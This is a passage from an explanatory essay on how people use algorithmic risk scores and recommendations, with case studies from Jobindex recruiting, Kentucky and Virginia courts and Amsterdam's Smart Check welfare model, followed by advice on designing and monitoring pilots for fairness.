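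Kaya and Bogers, one of whom works at Jobindex, conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest results. But recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The ratios also compare contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. If recruiters tended to skip the list for jobs in male-dominated fields, that alone could explain the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

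A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. When recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, while the candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters narrowed the AI's gap, although Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. That is possible, but difficult when the search results don't show anyone's gender. They also point out that the ratio rose with the attention candidates received. When recruiters used the list, it was 0.73 among candidates whose entries they saw, 0.78 among those they clicked on and 0.85 among those they contacted. Jobindex recruiters saw an average of 106 candidates per vacancy, while participants in the American experiment had four minutes and five résumés. Staff with little time and nearly identical candidates probably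 have less reason to disagree with a tool.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

American courts offer evidence from decisions with real consequences. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version used from March 2011, which added up points for factors such as past convictions and missed court dates. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, and judges saw only the category. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail.

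Judges often ignored the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Bail decisions changed more than the release rate did, probably because many defendants had already been paying bail and going home.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who got no recommendation, before and after the law. The recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. Before the law, the rates were nearly equal, at about 31% and 30%. Afterwards, Black defendants were less likely to get lenient bail than white defendants with the same scores. If judges had always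 followed the recommendations, the racial gap across all risk levels would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants more often had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of this difference came from variation between judges. When Albright allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less often, whatever the defendant's race.

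Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow the recommendation for 60% of each group. Another county has 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow it for 30% of each group. Every judge treats the two groups alike, but across both counties 57% of white defendants and only 45% of Black defendants benefit. Training individual judges not to discriminate wouldn't close this gap, because it arises from the counties using the recommendation at different rates.

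In Virginia, judges used their discretion partly to protect a group that the score disadvantaged. In the early 2000s, the state began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could keep low-risk offenders out of jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the score's cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified to be recommended for no jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges still jailed more than half of all the people who received that recommendation.

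Young people had much higher scores because age is a strong predictor of crime. Using the score raised their chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had fully complied. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they kept doing so. In overriding the score, they may have been pursuing a legitimate aim that it leaves out. Their overrides also limited what the score could achieve, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

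They found no change in racial disparities across the state, though their estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

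Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that authorised longer sentences for those at high risk but not shorter ones for those at low risk, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from blame. Albright offers a similar explanation for Kentucky, where a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

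Court records can't confirm such explanations, because they show what judges did but not why. In Kentucky, judges may also have taken the law as a sign of what legislators wanted. The law introduced the recommendation and, at the same time, required judges to consider the risk category. Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* estimates that judges were already using the category in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, it attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near the cutoff to the recommendation itself. Court records also can't fully show whether an override was correct, because nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released.

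### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its model for longer than most organisations do, but still got different results when it used the model on live cases. The city wanted the model to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias. Being selected is a burden here, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

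According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, and an employee would check the applications it flagged. The city said in the register that it had tested the model for bias and would decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for residents. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city then shared data on real applicants and several versions of the model with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partners, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

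Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. Before the pilot, the city ran the model on past applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Its chosen fairness measure was the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

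| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The last row shows a difference in the opposite direction, with flags more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones.

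The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. On the test data, the share of people wrongly flagged became almost equal in the two groups, but the disparity between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

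The city also compared the model with its caseworkers, who had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The original model had therefore introduced a bias against non-Dutch applicants that the caseworkers didn't have. After the reweighting, the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers.

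From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than the ones caseworkers used to pick. In late November the city announced it would shelve the project. A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project when the city consulted it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

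The training data can explain the increase in investigations. Over half of the past cases in it were labelled as deserving investigation, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate how many new applications need investigating, so too many will score above a cutoff chosen on the old data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

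The cutoff may also have contributed to the reversal. Suppose that for every 100 applicants in group A, 12 blameless people score above 0.7 and 3 score between 0.56 and 0.7, while in group B the numbers are 8 and 10. The model then wrongly flags more people from group A at a cutoff of 0.7 (12 against 8), but more from group B at 0.56 (18 against 15). If scores were higher in the pilot than in the tests, a similar reversal could have occurred without any new prejudice in the model.

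There are other possible explanations. The reweighting corrected a disparity in one set of past cases, and it could overcorrect if the next applicants were different. The city admitted that deciding what deserved investigation was subjective, and investigators may have judged differently once their decisions had consequences. Chance may also have contributed, and it is hard to rule out because Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error.

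The model failed to meet its aims, but the pilot can't show whether applicants were treated less fairly than they would have been without it. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody knows whom they would have flagged that summer. Stopping the pilot was still reasonable, because the model increased investigations without finding problems more reliably, which burdened applicants and brought the city little benefit.

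### When the people selected then fail

Three months of testing can reveal wrong decisions, but some harms appear later. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that a selection can meet a fairness criterion and still leave the group it was meant to help worse off.

Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

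75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Group B consists of five equally large sets of people, whose chances of repaying are 85%, 75%, 60%, 35% and 20%. The bank lends to the most reliable people first:

| Share of group B that gets a loan | Lowest chance of repaying | Average change in the whole group's credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | +8.3 |
| 40% | 75% | +12.0 |
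| 60% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 80% | 35% | −5.3 |

A bank that needs an 80% chance of repayment would lend only to applicants in the first row. Group B gains if demographic parity leads the bank to lend to 40% of both groups, but its average score falls if the bank lends to 80% of both. Equal opportunity can also lower group B's average score. If 93% of the people in group A who would repay get loans, the bank has to lend to about 80% of group B to reach the same share of those who would repay.

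Liu, Dean and colleagues also found that fairness criteria are more likely to help when the predictor underrates the disadvantaged group, because the additional borrowers are then more likely to repay than predicted. Their model covers a single round of decisions and measures how people fare by their credit scores, so it leaves out any other benefit of the loan. The same reasoning applies to a job or a university place if failing there is worse than never having been selected. An organisation can make failure less harmful, for instance by offering a longer repayment period or extra teaching.

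### Designing a pilot

A pilot should keep the existing procedure running for comparison. The organisation can assign cases at random to staff who work as before, staff who see a score, and staff who see a score and a recommendation. The Kentucky study shows why the last two groups should be separate. The tool should run in the background on every case, so that the organisation also knows what the tool alone would have chosen. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out methods for analysing such experiments and applies them to a risk score provided to American judges.

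When candidates compete for the same places, the organisation should assign whole pools to each test condition, because advice about one candidate affects the others' chances. Each member of staff should handle some pools in every condition, or differences between staff could look like effects of the tool. If staff are likely to apply what they learn from the scores to cases without them, separate teams for each condition are safer, but the pilot then needs many teams.

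The test also needs more cases than most organisations expect. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places under each procedure, and both procedures have an impact ratio of 0.82. The 95% confidence interval for one ratio divided by the other runs from 0.59 to 1.70, so the result is compatible with a large change in either direction. With ten times as many applicants and places, the interval would run from 0.85 to 1.18.

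For every case, the organisation should record:

- the score, the recommendation and the version of the tool;
- who made the decision, how long it took and what it was;
- in a random share of cases, what the staff member would have decided before seeing the score;
- the reason for each override, from a short list with room for a sentence of explanation;
- how the people selected turned out, and what independent assessors thought of a sample of those rejected.

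Candidates' group membership should be stored separately, where staff can't see it. An analyst can then work out r, a and b for each group, first overall and then for each member of staff. In the opening example, the analyst would find that staff accepted 90% of the people recommended from group A but only 70% of those from group B.

The right response to overrides depends on why staff made them. If many people in group B lacked a licence that the job requires and the tool ignores, the tool needs correcting. If staff were making allowances for something the organisation also cares about, as Virginia's judges did for youth, the organisation should write that into the selection rule so that everyone benefits equally. If staff gave vague reasons and the rejected candidates were as good as those who replaced them, a second person should approve overrides. A low rate of overrides isn't reassuring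 by itself, because staff may be copying the tool's mistakes.

Before the pilot starts, the organisation should decide what would make it stop the pilot. Some warning signs appear within days. If the tool flags or recommends far more people than it did in testing, staff should suspend it at once and find out why, without waiting to see how the cases turn out. Amsterdam might have caught its excess of investigations this way.

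Disparities between groups take longer to judge. Chance alone can push a fair tool's impact ratio below 0.8, as it did in about a quarter of selections in the earlier audit example. If the organisation checks four such selections separately and stops at the first low ratio, it will reject a fair tool about 68% of the time. It should combine the results as they come in and require stronger evidence at early checks than at the end. It should also stop if, by the planned end date, the tool has not improved on the existing procedure by an amount agreed beforehand.

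The organisation should keep measuring after the tool passes the pilot, because the way people use it and its effects can change. Virginia's judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time, while at Jobindex the gap between women and men narrowed over 27 months when recruiters used the AI's list. If the people selected can fail, for example by defaulting on a loan or dropping out of a course, the organisation should keep the programme small until the first of them have had time to repay or finish.
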